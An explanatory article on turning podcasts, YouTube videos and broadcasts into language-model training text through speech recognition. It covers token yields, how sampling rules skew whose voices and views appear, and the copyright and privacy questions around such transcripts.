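# Machine-transcribed speech as pretraining data and the biases it introduces

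## Why recorded speech is turned into training text, and how much it yields

Machine-transcribed speech is text that software produces from recordings of people talking, such as podcasts, online videos, lectures and broadcasts. Developers add it to the training data of language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write and answer questions. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it works through a huge body of text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as the stage where a model learns the structure of language and gains a broad base of world knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant with a chosen manner and rules.

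Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so 1,000 words make roughly 1,330 tokens.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text, and a machine transcript is ASR output that no person has corrected. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains how one widely known system, OpenAI's Whisper, does this. Whisper processes a recording in 30-second pieces. Every hundredth of a second, it measures the sound energy in each of 80 frequency bands, which gives a kind of picture of the sound. One half of the network, the encoder, processes that picture. The other half, the decoder, then produces the transcript one token at a time, predicting each token from the sound and the words already written. The decoder is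 therefore a small language model, and where the audio is unclear, it can use which words usually follow which. This often helps, but it can also put a likely word in the transcript in place of the word somebody said.

### From audio file to training document

The order of the steps varies between developers, but a typical pipeline runs like this:

1. The developer chooses recordings and settles the right to use them.
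2. Voice activity detection marks which stretches of audio contain speech, and the pipeline discards the rest.
3. Diarization works out which stretches belong to which speaker.
4. ASR converts the speech to text. Some developers skip this step and take a video's captions, the timed text supplied with it, which may come from a person or from the platform's own ASR.
5. Further checks look for text in the wrong language and for hallucinated text, meaning fluent words that match nothing in the recording.
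6. Filters remove duplicates and junk, often with the help of a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that the developer can drop the low-scoring ones.
7. The developer sets the mixture weight, the share of training text that comes from this source, by repeating the transcripts or thinning them out.

Machine-transcribed speech differs from ordinary web text in three ways that are easy to confuse. People talk differently from how they write, the people who make podcasts and videos talk about particular things and hold particular views, and the ASR makes mistakes. A perfect human transcript of the same podcasts would remove the mistakes but leave the style and opinions unchanged, so a measurement of "the effect of transcripts" means little unless we know which of these differences it measured.

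### Why developers want speech

The simplest reason for transcribing speech is the demand for more training text. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) restates a rule that much of the field has followed since 2022: the best number of training tokens and the best model size each grow with the square root of the computing budget. Quadrupling the budget therefore doubles the amount of text needed. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of 36 trillion tokens, double that of the previous generation. To help reach that size, Alibaba's Qwen team ran text recognition over a large volume of PDF-like documents, which added trillions of tokens that ordinary web scraping had missed. Transcription similarly extracts text from audio recordings.

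Speech also contains things that writing mostly lacks. Pelloin, Dary and colleagues (2022), in *ASR-Generated Text for Language Model Pre-training Applied to Speech Tasks*, point out that even forums and social media, despite their loose grammar, leave out much of what happens in conversation, such as people holding or grabbing the floor, correcting themselves mid-sentence, and talking over each other. They also suggest that transcripts might help with languages that have little written text but plenty of recordings.

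Speech recognition is likely to be weakest in the languages where transcripts would add most, because a language with little text on the internet will usually have few transcribed recordings there too. Of the 680,000 hours of audio on which OpenAI trained Whisper, only 117,000 covered the 96 languages other than English, an average of about 1,200 hours per language. Another 125,000 hours paired speech in other languages with English translations.

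A more general objection is that talk contains little knowledge. An hour of chat holds very little mathematics, for example, so it would do little to make a model better at the subject. The OpenMOSS team in Shanghai, who build models that converse by voice, criticize the "low knowledge density" of natural speech in *MOSS-Speech* (2025). They therefore had a speech synthesizer read educational web pages aloud and added about 142,000 hours of the result to their training data. Technical talk contains more knowledge, but it is also hard for ASR to transcribe. The system that Pelloin and colleagues used had a fixed vocabulary of 160,000 words, so it could not correctly transcribe a name or term outside it. Whisper assembles words from fragments and has no such limit, although it still guesses from context.

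Developers still have reason to use speech despite this, but "more text" is too crude a description of what they get from it.

### From French television to GPT-4

Pelloin and colleagues knew of only one earlier language model trained on ASR output, which had used 2,000 hours of speech. They transcribed 350,000 hours of television and radio from the archive of INA, the French national audiovisual institute. The recordings dated from 2013 to 2020, and much of the material was rolling news captured between 6 a.m. and midnight. The transcripts had no punctuation or capital letters. On test recordings, the word error rate (substituted, deleted and inserted words, divided by the number of words actually spoken) was between 8.8% and 12.1%. The resulting FlauBERT-Oral models matched or outperformed their text-only parent model on several tasks involving spoken French.

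OpenAI released Whisper as a free download the same year. Soon afterwards, people on an internet forum estimated how many tokens it could extract from YouTube, podcasts and phone calls, and predicted that developers would train language models on the transcripts. Others replied that developers would skip transcripts and train on the audio itself, and both predictions have turned out partly right.

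When Radford and colleagues built Whisper, they tried to keep machine transcripts out of its training data. Many of the transcripts they collected from the internet were the output of older ASR systems, so they wrote rules to detect and remove them, such as discarding any transcript entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case. They did not want Whisper to learn what they called "transcript-ese", and they cited research showing that mixing human and machine-made training data had significantly impaired translation systems. Their concern was with training speech recognizers, and it does not necessarily apply to language models, which train on transcripts alongside many other kinds of text.

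In April 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than one million hours of YouTube videos and had trained GPT-4 on the text. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*, the newspaper's sources said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of Whisper's authors, helped collect the videos. Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio* says that OpenAI did this because it was short of reliable English text by 2021, and that several employees objected. (The "millions" in the headline is an error; the article says one million.) Techzine also repeats the newspaper's claim that Google trains its models on YouTube data.

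This is the best-known case of the practice, but the evidence for it is limited. The Times report is detailed and plausible, but it relies on people the newspaper did not name, and Fortune (2024) and the other outlets repeated it without confirming it independently. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo, and a Google spokesperson referred only to "unconfirmed reports". The Times was also suing OpenAI over copyright when it published the report.

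### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The fullest account of the practice comes from an open project whose output anyone can inspect. Kandpal and colleagues hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels, collected over 1.1 million openly licensed videos from them, and used Whisper to transcribe more than 470,000 hours of audio.

Commercial developers disclose far less, though more than they used to. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 1 million hours each of audio and video, the highest band on the form, and more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It describes the audio and video as "represented in part through transcripts". OpenAI had already listed speech datasets "distributed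 with captions, transcripts, metadata, or related text" for GPT-5.2, and used the same wording for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra does not name YouTube or state whether people or software made the transcripts. Because they cover more than a million hours, most are probably ASR output, but this is an inference that nobody outside the company can check. A large stock of human-made transcripts does exist. Whisper's training set held 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, even after its creators had removed the transcripts they recognized as machine-made.

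Other developers disclose even less. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) reports between 10,000 and 1 million hours of audio for its Apertus 1.5 model, including recordings paired with transcripts. Google (2026) lists speech recordings and video among the training data of Gemini 3 Pro. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google confirms that pretraining included speech but declines to give further details "for security reasons".

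The vagueness is partly deliberate, since the form asks for sizes only in broad ranges to protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. AIAL, a research group in Ireland, grades the summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) finds that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the form asks for them. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with 46 further models that appear to need a summary but lack one. Claims that a particular company trained on a particular creator's recordings therefore still come mostly from journalists and plaintiffs in lawsuits, and a plaintiff's allegation is weaker evidence than a company's admission until a court has tested it.

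### How much text an hour yields

Pelloin and colleagues got 3.5 billion words from 350,000 hours of French speech, or 10,000 words an hour. At that rate, a million hours would give 10 billion words, or about 13 billion tokens. That is about 0.04% of the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3.

| Hours of recordings | Words | Tokens | Compared with 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350,000 (the French corpus) | 3.5 billion | 4.7 billion | 0.013% |
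| 1 million | 10 billion | 13 billion | 0.04% |
| 100 million | 1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 3.7% |
| 2.7 billion | 27 trillion | 36 trillion | 100% |

The rate of 10,000 words an hour, or 167 a minute, is rough. It is close to non-stop talk, as expected of news channels, but general internet audio has much more music and silence. When the OpenMOSS team ran voice activity detection over 9 million hours from the internet, about 4 million hours of speech remained. At that ratio, an hour of raw audio yields about 4,500 words. However, the French count leaves out repeated segments, which would make the rate too low. The conversion to tokens is also approximate because it applies the English ratio to French words. An error of a factor of two in either direction would still leave the million-hour figure below a tenth of a percent.

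Transcripts of the million hours in the Times report would therefore make up only a tiny fraction of a large training run today. Newer runs are even larger, and Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on its release. The transcripts would matter more in a small run. They would equal 1.3% of the 1 trillion tokens on which Kandpal and colleagues trained one of their models.

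Transcripts add little text for most developers, so the case for using them has to rest on their content. The exception is a developer with access to audio on the scale of a whole platform. Xiaomi reports in *MiMo-Audio* (2025) that it trained a speech model on over 100 million hours of audio, and transcripts of that much talk could make up several percent of the text in even a very large training run. Even if transcripts are a small share overall, they could be most of a model's training text on a subject, or in a dialect or language, that is recorded but rarely written about or written down. Other text would then do little to correct their errors. Developers can also raise the share of transcripts by repeating them in training.

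### Training on the audio itself

A transcript discards tone of voice, laughter, hesitation and accent. The alternative is to train the model on audio directly. The developer first trains a tokenizer, a network that converts audio into a sequence of codes from a fixed set. The language model then learns to predict these codes as it predicts text.

Training directly on audio requires much longer sequences than training on transcripts. Xiaomi's tokenizer produces 200 codes for every second of sound, or 720,000 an hour, which is more than fifty times the roughly 13,000 text tokens in a transcript of an hour of talk. Xiaomi shortens the sequence by bundling the codes, so the main model handles 6.25 bundles a second, or 22,500 an hour. This is still well above the text count, although each bundle carries information about the voice that no transcript has. For a model that produces only text, as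 OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, learning what people said still takes less compute from transcripts than from audio.

Developers who train on audio directly still make transcripts, partly to select data. Xiaomi runs ASR over its recordings and has a model score the resulting text for conversational quality, knowledge density and logical reasoning. Those scores help decide which audio is used to train the speech model. Transcripts also help tie sound to meaning. The OpenMOSS team transcribed their podcasts, cut the audio into chunks of three to six seconds, and built sequences in which some chunks appear as sound and others as text, so that the model has to follow the content across both. They chose podcasts because the clean recordings gave more reliable transcripts, and used the noisier video material without transcripts. Earlier work reviewed in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models*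 had found that mixing in text this way speeds up learning compared with sound alone. In the *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026), transcription and related tasks make up 30% of the default training mix, and plain text another 30%.

The plain text is included because these models get most of their knowledge from it. Xiaomi and the OpenMOSS team both started with trained text models and added audio input and speech output. Adding speech can make a model worse. The OpenMOSS team cite an earlier system, SpiritLM, whose score on a standard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge fell from 45.3 to 36.9 after it was trained on speech. Xiaomi's model scored 72.5 on a written version of that exam and 69.1 when both question and answer were spoken. That 3.4-point gap was the smallest among the four models Xiaomi compared, and the largest was 58.9 points.

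Training directly on audio therefore reduces dependence on ASR less than the forum writers imagined. In the first of Xiaomi's two training stages, the model takes in audio but is trained only to predict the accompanying text. The OpenMOSS team trained the speech-encoding part of its tokenizer only on transcription. Where the target text came from ASR, it contains the recognizer's regular errors, and speakers whom the recognizer transcribes poorly are likely to score badly when the pipeline filters recordings.

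## Choosing recordings, and whom popularity selects

McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, put the number of videos on YouTube at nearly 15 billion in June 2024, so even a developer who wants a million hours of speech has to leave almost everything out. The rule for choosing recordings decides who speaks in the training text, and no later step can bring back the people it missed. Each of the common rules leans towards something:

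| Rule for choosing | What it over-represents |
|---|---|
| Take everything in a public feed or directory | Prolific publishers, and whatever was in the news at the time |
| Draw recordings at random | Uploads that almost nobody watches, many with little speech |
| Follow charts or view counts | A few large shows, and the subjects that draw big audiences |
| Pick channels by hand or by search term | The tastes and guesses of whoever wrote the list |
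| Keep what ASR transcribes well | Good microphones, clear voices and familiar accents |

Whether a sample over-represents some recordings depends on what it is compared with. A random sample of uploads is representative of what people upload but a poor guide to what they watch.

### A near-complete catalogue of podcasts

Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024) built the closest thing to a census of podcasts, which they describe in *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus*. They tried to collect every English-language episode from May and June 2020 that was still online. They started from Podcast Index, a directory of more than 4 million shows, and followed each show's RSS feed, the public file that lists its episodes. About 273,000 English-language shows had released episodes in those two months, and they obtained audio from 247,000 of them, for a total of 1.3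 million episodes.

They transcribed more than 650,000 hours with a small version of Whisper, chosen as a compromise between accuracy and speed. They then dropped any episode in which a single four-word phrase made up over 5% of all such phrases, a sign that Whisper had got stuck repeating itself. That removed about 11% of the episodes and left 1.1 million transcripts with 6.6 billion words. The yield was a little over 10,000 words an hour, similar to French television. At the same rate of publication, a full year of English podcasts would come to about 53 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the text used to train Qwen3.

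Religion was by far the largest category by number of episodes, and the vast majority of these were recorded Christian sermons. Society, education, business, sports and news followed. Litterer and colleagues ran diarization on 370,000 episodes and, ignoring any voice with less than 5% of the talking time, found that 37% had one speaker and 39% had two. A developer who uses the whole catalogue to teach a model conversation will therefore get a lot of monologue, some of it scripted.

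A few companies store most of the files. Anchor, which Spotify owns, held nearly six times as many of the podcasts as SoundCloud, the next largest service. If a developer finds episodes through one such company, that company could cut off much of the supply by changing its access rules.

Litterer and colleagues trained a classifier to label each name in episode descriptions and opening remarks as a host, a guest or someone merely mentioned. It labelled 88% of test names correctly and found at least one host or guest in 49% of episodes. Its mistakes included labelling the actor Ryan Reynolds a podcast host because of a common advertisement. Sports, business and news shows had the most guests, while religion and society shows had far fewer. Sports and business guests mostly moved among shows in their own category. Some guests appeared often, including Matt Ridley, who was on 21 episodes in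 the two months. Even if a developer limits how much text each show supplies, the data can still contain the same guest making the same points on twenty shows.

Collecting everything from a short period also skews the text toward that period's events. Police killed George Floyd in late May 2020, and by the end of June 21% of shows had mentioned him by name. Even in sports, about 20% of episodes mentioned him at the peak. A model trained on this corpus would get far more text about the pandemic and racial justice than it would from the same number of episodes spread over ten years. The corpus also lacks podcasts that exist only as video and shows without a public feed, such as Joe Rogan's, which was exclusive to Spotify.

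### What the charts select

Top-chart podcasts cover a very different mix of topics. For *A Profile of the Top-Ranked Podcasts in the U.S.* (2023), Pew Research Center averaged each show's position in the daily top-200 lists of Apple Podcasts and Spotify from April to September 2022, then combined the top 300 from each service into a list of 451. True crime was the main topic of 24% of these shows, followed by politics and government (10%) and entertainment (9%). PR Daily's *This is what the most popular podcasts have in common* reproduces the ranking, in which religion comes after history (4%).

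Some of this gap comes from different ways of counting. Pew assigned topics to shows, whereas Litterer and colleagues counted episodes under categories that podcasters chose, so a church that posts every service counts many times. But this difference alone seems unlikely to explain religion's drop from first place to near the bottom. The charts also favour organizations. Only 31% of the top shows were independent, though there is no matching figure for the full catalogue.

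Evidence on the sex of speakers is limited. Litterer and colleagues cite earlier research finding that men are over-represented among the hosts of top shows. In their own corpus, average vocal pitch was lowest in science, leisure and technology podcasts, which they think may reflect a shortage of women. Pitch is a rough proxy for sex, and neither finding establishes whether podcasts in the charts have a larger share of male speakers than the catalogue as a whole.

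Political talk has been studied more. Brookings' *Audible reckoning* (2023) covers 36,603 episodes of 79 political series, drawn from two of Apple's top-100 lists and the app's recommendations. The sample had more conservative series than liberal ones, though fewer than twice as many. But the conservative series had released an average of 620 episodes each, against 275 for the liberal ones, so conservative episodes outnumbered liberal ones by between two and four and a half to one. *Bannon's War Room* released up to four episodes a day, and *Pod Save America* about two a week. A developer who downloads every episode of every charting show therefore weights each host by how much that host talks. YouTube has the same pattern. Pew Research Center (2019) studied a week of uploads from popular channels and found that the 14% of channels that posted ten or more videos produced 75% of the uploads.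 Of the English-language videos it coded, 12% were about current events or politics.

To measure the podcasts' accuracy, Brookings compared machine transcripts of the 79 series with claims that the fact-checkers PolitiFact and Snopes had rated, and with lists of key terms about the 2020 election and the pandemic. At least one episode in 20 contained a false or unsubstantiated claim, and nearly 70% of the podcasters had shared one. Between the election and 6 January 2021, election-fraud claims appeared in more than 28% of episodes. The true figures are probably higher, because the speech recognizer garbled some names, including Anthony Fauci's, and the search then missed them. But the count also depends on which claims the fact-checkers chose to examine, and they may not have scrutinized both sides equally.

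Ten series, all with conservative-leaning hosts, accounted for more than 60% of the false claims. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025) found a similar concentration of abusive exchanges in political podcasts. Five shows supplied 63.6% of the abusive exchanges on right-leaning channels, and two supplied about 45% of those on left-leaning channels. A developer could therefore remove much of the worst material by reviewing a dozen shows by hand.

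The choice of platform matters too. *Podcast Outcasts* (2024) compared popular podcasts on YouTube with those on Rumble, a rival video site. Of Rumble's most popular topics, 70% were also leading topics in a sample of right-leaning political podcasts and 50% in left-leaning ones, with some topics matching both. YouTube's popular topics overlapped less with political podcasts of any kind.

### YouTube at random

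YouTube offers no way to draw a random sample of its videos. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) made one by trying random 11-character video identifiers until they had found enough real videos. This is slow, but it gave them a sample to test a shortcut against. Searching YouTube for the first few characters of an identifier followed by a hyphen returns up to 20 videos whose identifiers begin that way. The two methods gave similar samples, and McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman used the shortcut to collect 246,381 videos for their 2025 study.

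The random sample looks little like the YouTube that most people know. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, 2023) reports that, among the videos researchers watched from the first sample, nearly 30% were about video games and about 3% were religious. Uploaders had labeled under 13% of videos as gaming, because more than half of all videos had the default label, "people and blogs". Self-chosen categories in podcast directories may mislead in the same way. About 32% of the videos with an identifiable language were in English, so an English-only corpus excludes most of the site. TikTok is even less American. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) reports that most TikTok videos come from outside the United States and that the platform is now most popular in Asia.

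The median English-language video in the 2025 study had 38 views. The top 1% of videos received 85% of all views and the top 10% received 98%, so a developer who samples by views will almost never pick a video from the remaining 90%.

Even a random sample of videos, once transcribed, produces a corpus that comes mostly from long recordings, such as lectures, meetings and game streams. The median English video lasted 119 seconds, but a few very long ones raised the mean to 635. The distribution of lengths that McGrady and colleagues give implies that the 12% of videos longer than 20 minutes hold at least 60% of the running time.

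Another way to sample YouTube is to start from a list of channels. *TubeCensus* (2026) provides 106 million channel identifiers. Its estimate of 46.3 videos per channel implies about 4.9 billion videos, or 30–36% of YouTube. The list relies on the Internet Archive's captures, where many small channels rarely appear, so it probably misses small channels more often than large ones.

| | Nearly all English podcasts | Top-chart podcasts | Random YouTube videos |
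|---|---|---|---|
| Largest topic | Religion, mostly sermons | True crime, 24% of shows | Video games, nearly 30% of videos |
| Religion | Largest category | 4% of shows or less | About 3% of videos |
| Politics | News is the sixth-largest category | 10% of shows on politics and government | Few videos labelled news and politics, fewest in English |
| Sex of speakers | Only indirect evidence, from pitch | More men among hosts | No figure |
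| Country or language | English only | US charts, shows mainly in English | About a third in English |
| Factual reliability | No figure | A false claim in at least 1 in 20 episodes of political shows | No figure |

The Brookings study in the last row has no figures for unpopular podcasts, so we can't use it to judge whether popular shows are less accurate than the rest.

### What journalists found in training sets

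Journalists have searched several public training datasets to see which channels they include. Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI* examined YouTube Subtitles, a collection of 489 million words of captions from 173,536 videos on more than 48,000 channels. The collection was part of the Pile, an open dataset that Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic all used. Its creator had found the videos with 495 search terms, including "quantum chromodynamics", "cake recipe", "Ben Shapiro" and "flat earth".

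Choosing videos by search term produces an odd mix of channels. The collection had 871 videos from the educational channel Crash Course but only two from MrBeast, who had 289 million subscribers. It also had 146 from Einstein Parrot, a channel about a talking African grey parrot, which may well have been included because "Einstein" was one of the search terms.

The Atlantic compiled a larger inventory of datasets made mostly for video generators. It includes over 15.8 million videos from more than 2 million channels, according to No Film School's *Big Tech Scraped Nearly 16 Million YouTube Videos to Train AI*. Established broadcasters and lecture series feature heavily. Creator Handbook's *Tool reveals how many YouTube videos are used in AI training data* gives nearly 50,000 videos from TED and more than 33,000 from the BBC. Nieman Lab (2025) searched the same database and found more than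 88,000 from Fox News and its sister channels. Among individual commentators, however, the left was better represented, with more than 15,000 videos from the progressive host David Pakman, 460 from the conservative Ben Shapiro, and none from Steven Crowder. Crowder's show is one of the five that contributed most to the right-leaning total in *Toxicity Begets Toxicity*.

Apple's charts produced a corpus of political talk with a conservative majority, while the video datasets left out several of the best-known conservative commentators. Both results could have arisen without anyone intending them. The video company Runway tagged the Wall Street Journal's channel "lot of graphics" and the Washington Post's as having plenty of background footage. These are sensible criteria for a video generator and have nothing to do with opinions. Selection for visual qualities also makes these inventories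 weak evidence about language models. The Atlantic itself warns, in a note reprinted in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025), that companies may have left out some of the listed videos when they trained their products.

Open datasets differ just as much. Kandpal and colleagues picked their channels by hand, partly to avoid uploaders who had no right to license what they posted. They looked for original speech, and their selection includes lectures, tutorials, reviews, video essays, speeches and vlogs. The average channel supplies about 235 hours, so each choice strongly affects the dataset. YouTube-Commons instead takes videos that carry an open licence. Oumi, which makes software for training models, describes it as nearly 45 billion words from 721,136 channels. That count includes automatic translations, and each video has about seven transcripts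 on average.

### Selecting for clean audio

Developers can select speakers without deciding whom to include. The OpenMOSS team's preference for cleanly recorded podcasts strongly affected whose words reached the model as text. *MOSS-Speech* lists 1.5 million hours of real recordings, mainly podcasts, in the part of the data that mixes sound with transcripts, and another 2.3 million hours, mainly video, in the part that is sound alone. A developer who applied the same rule to a text-only model could not use the untranscribed part and would lose about 60% of the speech, along with most of the people who post videos but don't make podcasts.

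Filters on the transcripts have a similar effect. Whisper tends to repeat text during silence and music, and when speakers switch between languages. The rule that removed 11% of episodes from the podcast corpus therefore probably removed bilingual shows more often than others, and Litterer and colleagues warn that it may disproportionately affect groups that are already marginalized. A confidence threshold can remove far more. McGrady and colleagues wanted at least three quarters of the videos in each sample to be in the language Whisper had detected. For English, this required a threshold so high that only 36% of the 92,851 videos detected as English passed, compared with 86% for Spanish. Many of the rejected videos were probably music or misidentified, but the researchers suspect that the variety of English accents and dialects also contributed.

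These filters probably reinforce the effect of popularity. Successful shows can afford studios and sound engineers, so a developer who keeps only clean audio will tend to keep successful shows, even without checking popularity rankings.

### Ten shows in a thousand

An example shows how much the sampling rule matters. Suppose a directory lists 1,000 shows, ten of which account for 60% of listening, and a developer wants 10 million words.

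If the developer samples every show equally, each supplies 10,000 words, and the top ten together supply 1% of the text. Sampling by audience raises their share to 60%, so each of the ten supplies 600,000 words on average, and each of the other 990 about 4,000. At 10,000 words an hour, 600,000 words takes 60 hours of talk. If a top show has recorded less than that, the developer must repeat some of it.

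The effective number of shows, 1 / Σ*w*², where *w* is each show's share of the words, is a useful summary of how concentrated a corpus is. A corpus divided equally among that many shows would be just as concentrated.

| Sampling rule | Share from the top ten | Effective number of shows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal words from each show | 1% | 1,000 |
| Everything published, if the top ten publish five times as much as the others | 4.8% | 872 |
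| In proportion to the square root of audience | 11% | 500 |
| In proportion to audience | 60% | 28 |

A thousand shows sampled in proportion to audience size are about as varied as 28 shows sampled equally. Weighting shows by the square root of audience size is a reasonable compromise for a developer who wants popularity to have some influence.

Suppose that half of the top ten shows and a tenth of the others regularly repeat some false claim. Those shows would supply about 10% of the text under equal sampling and 34% under audience sampling. If none of the top ten repeated it, switching from equal to audience sampling would instead reduce the share from shows that do from 10% to 4%. The effect of sampling by audience therefore depends heavily on a few hosts. These figures don't show whether a model would pick up the hosts' opinions.

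### Is popular material better, or more representative?

Choosing recordings by popularity has some merit. Pew classed 38% of top podcasts as deep reporting or explanation, and 18% belonged to news organizations, many of which presumably have editors. Random YouTube videos include three-second clips and footage with only game noise, which make poor training data.

But popularity measures attention, which people can win in other ways. In January 2026 YouTube removed 16 channels that were mass-producing low-effort videos and had 35 million subscribers between them, according to The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI Slop Problem and How Marketers Can Compete* repeats the Guardian's finding that nearly a tenth of the 100 fastest-growing channels published only AI-generated material. In 404 Media's *AI-Generated Boring History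 Videos Are Flooding YouTube and Drowning Out Real History*, historians who research their own videos said automated ones were crowding them out. A developer who selects recordings by view count today will transcribe some text that another language model wrote. View counts also change when the platform changes its rules. The Next Web reports that YouTube's changes have cut the reach of people who make their own videos but never show their faces.

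The claim about listeners is stronger. Pew found that the subjects of top podcasts broadly match what American listeners say they like. However, only 49% of American adults had listened to a podcast in the previous year, and Apple and Spotify do not publish how they compile their charts, which may include shows that are merely getting attention. The transcripts also contain the speakers' words, not the listeners'. If a million women listen to one man, the model trains on his sentences. Weighting recordings by audience size makes sense for a developer who wants a model to know what people have been hearing, but sampling speakers equally is better for teaching it how people talk or what they think.

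### An audit for the builder

A developer can check most of this with records that the pipeline already produces.

1. Record the show or channel, platform, date, length, audience and selection rule for every recording, including the ones that later steps discard.
2. Add up the words from each show after any repetition, then calculate the share of the largest 1% of shows and the effective number of shows. Do the same for named guests where possible.
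3. Build a reference sample. For podcasts, draw shows at random from Podcast Index over the same dates. For YouTube, Zheng and colleagues run a website, TubeStats, that converts a view count into a percentile: 150 views puts a video at the 68th. New random samples are getting harder to draw, because YouTube now blocks many automated queries, which they attribute partly to AI companies' scraping.
4. Pick 400 words at random from the corpus and read the transcripts they come from. Choosing words rather than files gives long and repeated transcripts their proper weight. Code each one for topic, political leaning, country and, where the recording makes it clear, the sex of the speaker, then code 400 from the reference sample in the same way. Each percentage will be accurate to within about 5 points.
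5. Compare the groups before and after every filter. If a filter keeps 90% of studio interviews and 50% of phone recordings, listen to some of the rejected audio before accepting the loss.
6. Search for claims that fact-checkers have rejected, as Brookings did, and read each match, because the speaker may be refuting the claim. Then check how many shows account for most of the real cases.
7. Cap the largest shows or switch to square-root weights, and repeat the second and fourth steps on the new mixture.

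## Whose permission is needed

After choosing recordings, a developer has to find out who could object to their use. For example, a host might upload to YouTube an hour-long interview show in which a guest answers questions, a caller describes her sister's depression, and a song plays for twenty seconds. Transcribing the episode copies the audio and then produces a written copy of everyone's words, and the host can give permission for only some of this copying.

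Permission rules also affect bias. People who put an open licence on their videos are not a random sample of speakers, so a developer who accepts only their recordings adds another selection rule to those already described.

### The people in one recording

| Who | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader who made the recording | Copyright, subject to fair use | Copyright, subject to the data-mining exceptions |
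| Platform | Terms of service | Terms of service, with less force against research organizations |
| Guests and callers | Possibly copyright in their own words, plus some state privacy law | Possibly copyright, plus data protection law |
| People talked about | Little beyond defamation law | Data protection law |
| Owners of music and clips | Separate copyrights, including in lyrics | Separate copyrights, including in lyrics |

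In the United States, whoever makes a recording normally owns the copyright in it. Copying it without permission is infringement unless an exception applies, mainly fair use. To decide whether a use is fair, courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A transcript copies every word, and some publishers sell transcripts, so the last two factors could count against a developer. For interviews, the US Copyright Office generally assumes that the interviewer and interviewee each own the copyright in their own words unless they have agreed otherwise.

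The European Union has no general fair use rule, but its 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining (automated analysis) of works that the miner can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organizations have a stronger exception, which neither an owner's opt-out nor a website's terms can override. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting owners' reservations. Reserving the right is awkward for speech on large platforms, because a podcaster on YouTube owns the rights but doesn't control the site's machine-readable signals.

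Music in a recording can add further owners, because a transcript drops the melody but can keep the lyrics, which have their own copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court of first instance found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics that its models had memorized, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover this.

Privacy law differs much more between the two. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal basis for using information about any identifiable living person, even if someone said it in public. Getting consent from every speaker in a million hours of audio is impractical, so developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing their purpose against the effect on the people concerned. European data protection authorities accepted in December 2024 that this can justify training a model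 in some cases. Developers must also let people object.

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion or politics. A guest who discusses his own depression on air has arguably made it public himself, which lifts that protection. The caller cannot lift it on her sister's behalf. This problem is likely common because so many podcasts are religious.

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and laws in states such as California largely exempt publicly available information. Illinois, however, requires companies to get written consent before collecting a "voiceprint". Diarization software compares numerical profiles of voices, so storing those profiles to recognize the same guest across shows is legally riskier than labeling a voice "speaker 2" and deleting the profiles.

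A speaker may not have consented, in the ordinary sense, to a use that is legally permitted. A guest who gave an interview in 2014 agreed to be heard by that show's audience. The guest may have signed a release that lets the host do anything with the recording, but probably neither of them was thinking of language models. Kandpal and colleagues note that creators rarely give explicit consent for their work to be used in training, and that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023, as people learned how developers were using their material.

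### What each side can argue

Developers point out that anyone can listen to these recordings for free. They argue that a model learns patterns from the transcripts and does not replace the recordings, since nobody who wants to hear a comedian will read a chatbot's output instead. Licensing would also mean finding and paying hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom contributed a tiny share of the text.

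The first American rulings on fair use in AI training gave developers some support. The *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World keeps updated, lists three from 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but did not excuse the company for keeping pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors who sued had shown little evidence of harm to their market. Judge Stephanos Bibas had earlier rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. All three cases concerned written works, but they suggest that a court would look closely at how a developer obtained its recordings and whether its product competes with them.

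The US government has also sided with the developers, arguing in a September 2026 filing in the OpenAI cases that limiting language models through a mistaken view of fair use would hold back scientific and creative progress (United States, 2026). This is a reason for Congress or a court to want a generous rule, but it doesn't answer a podcaster who asks why she should be made worse off for the sake of that progress.

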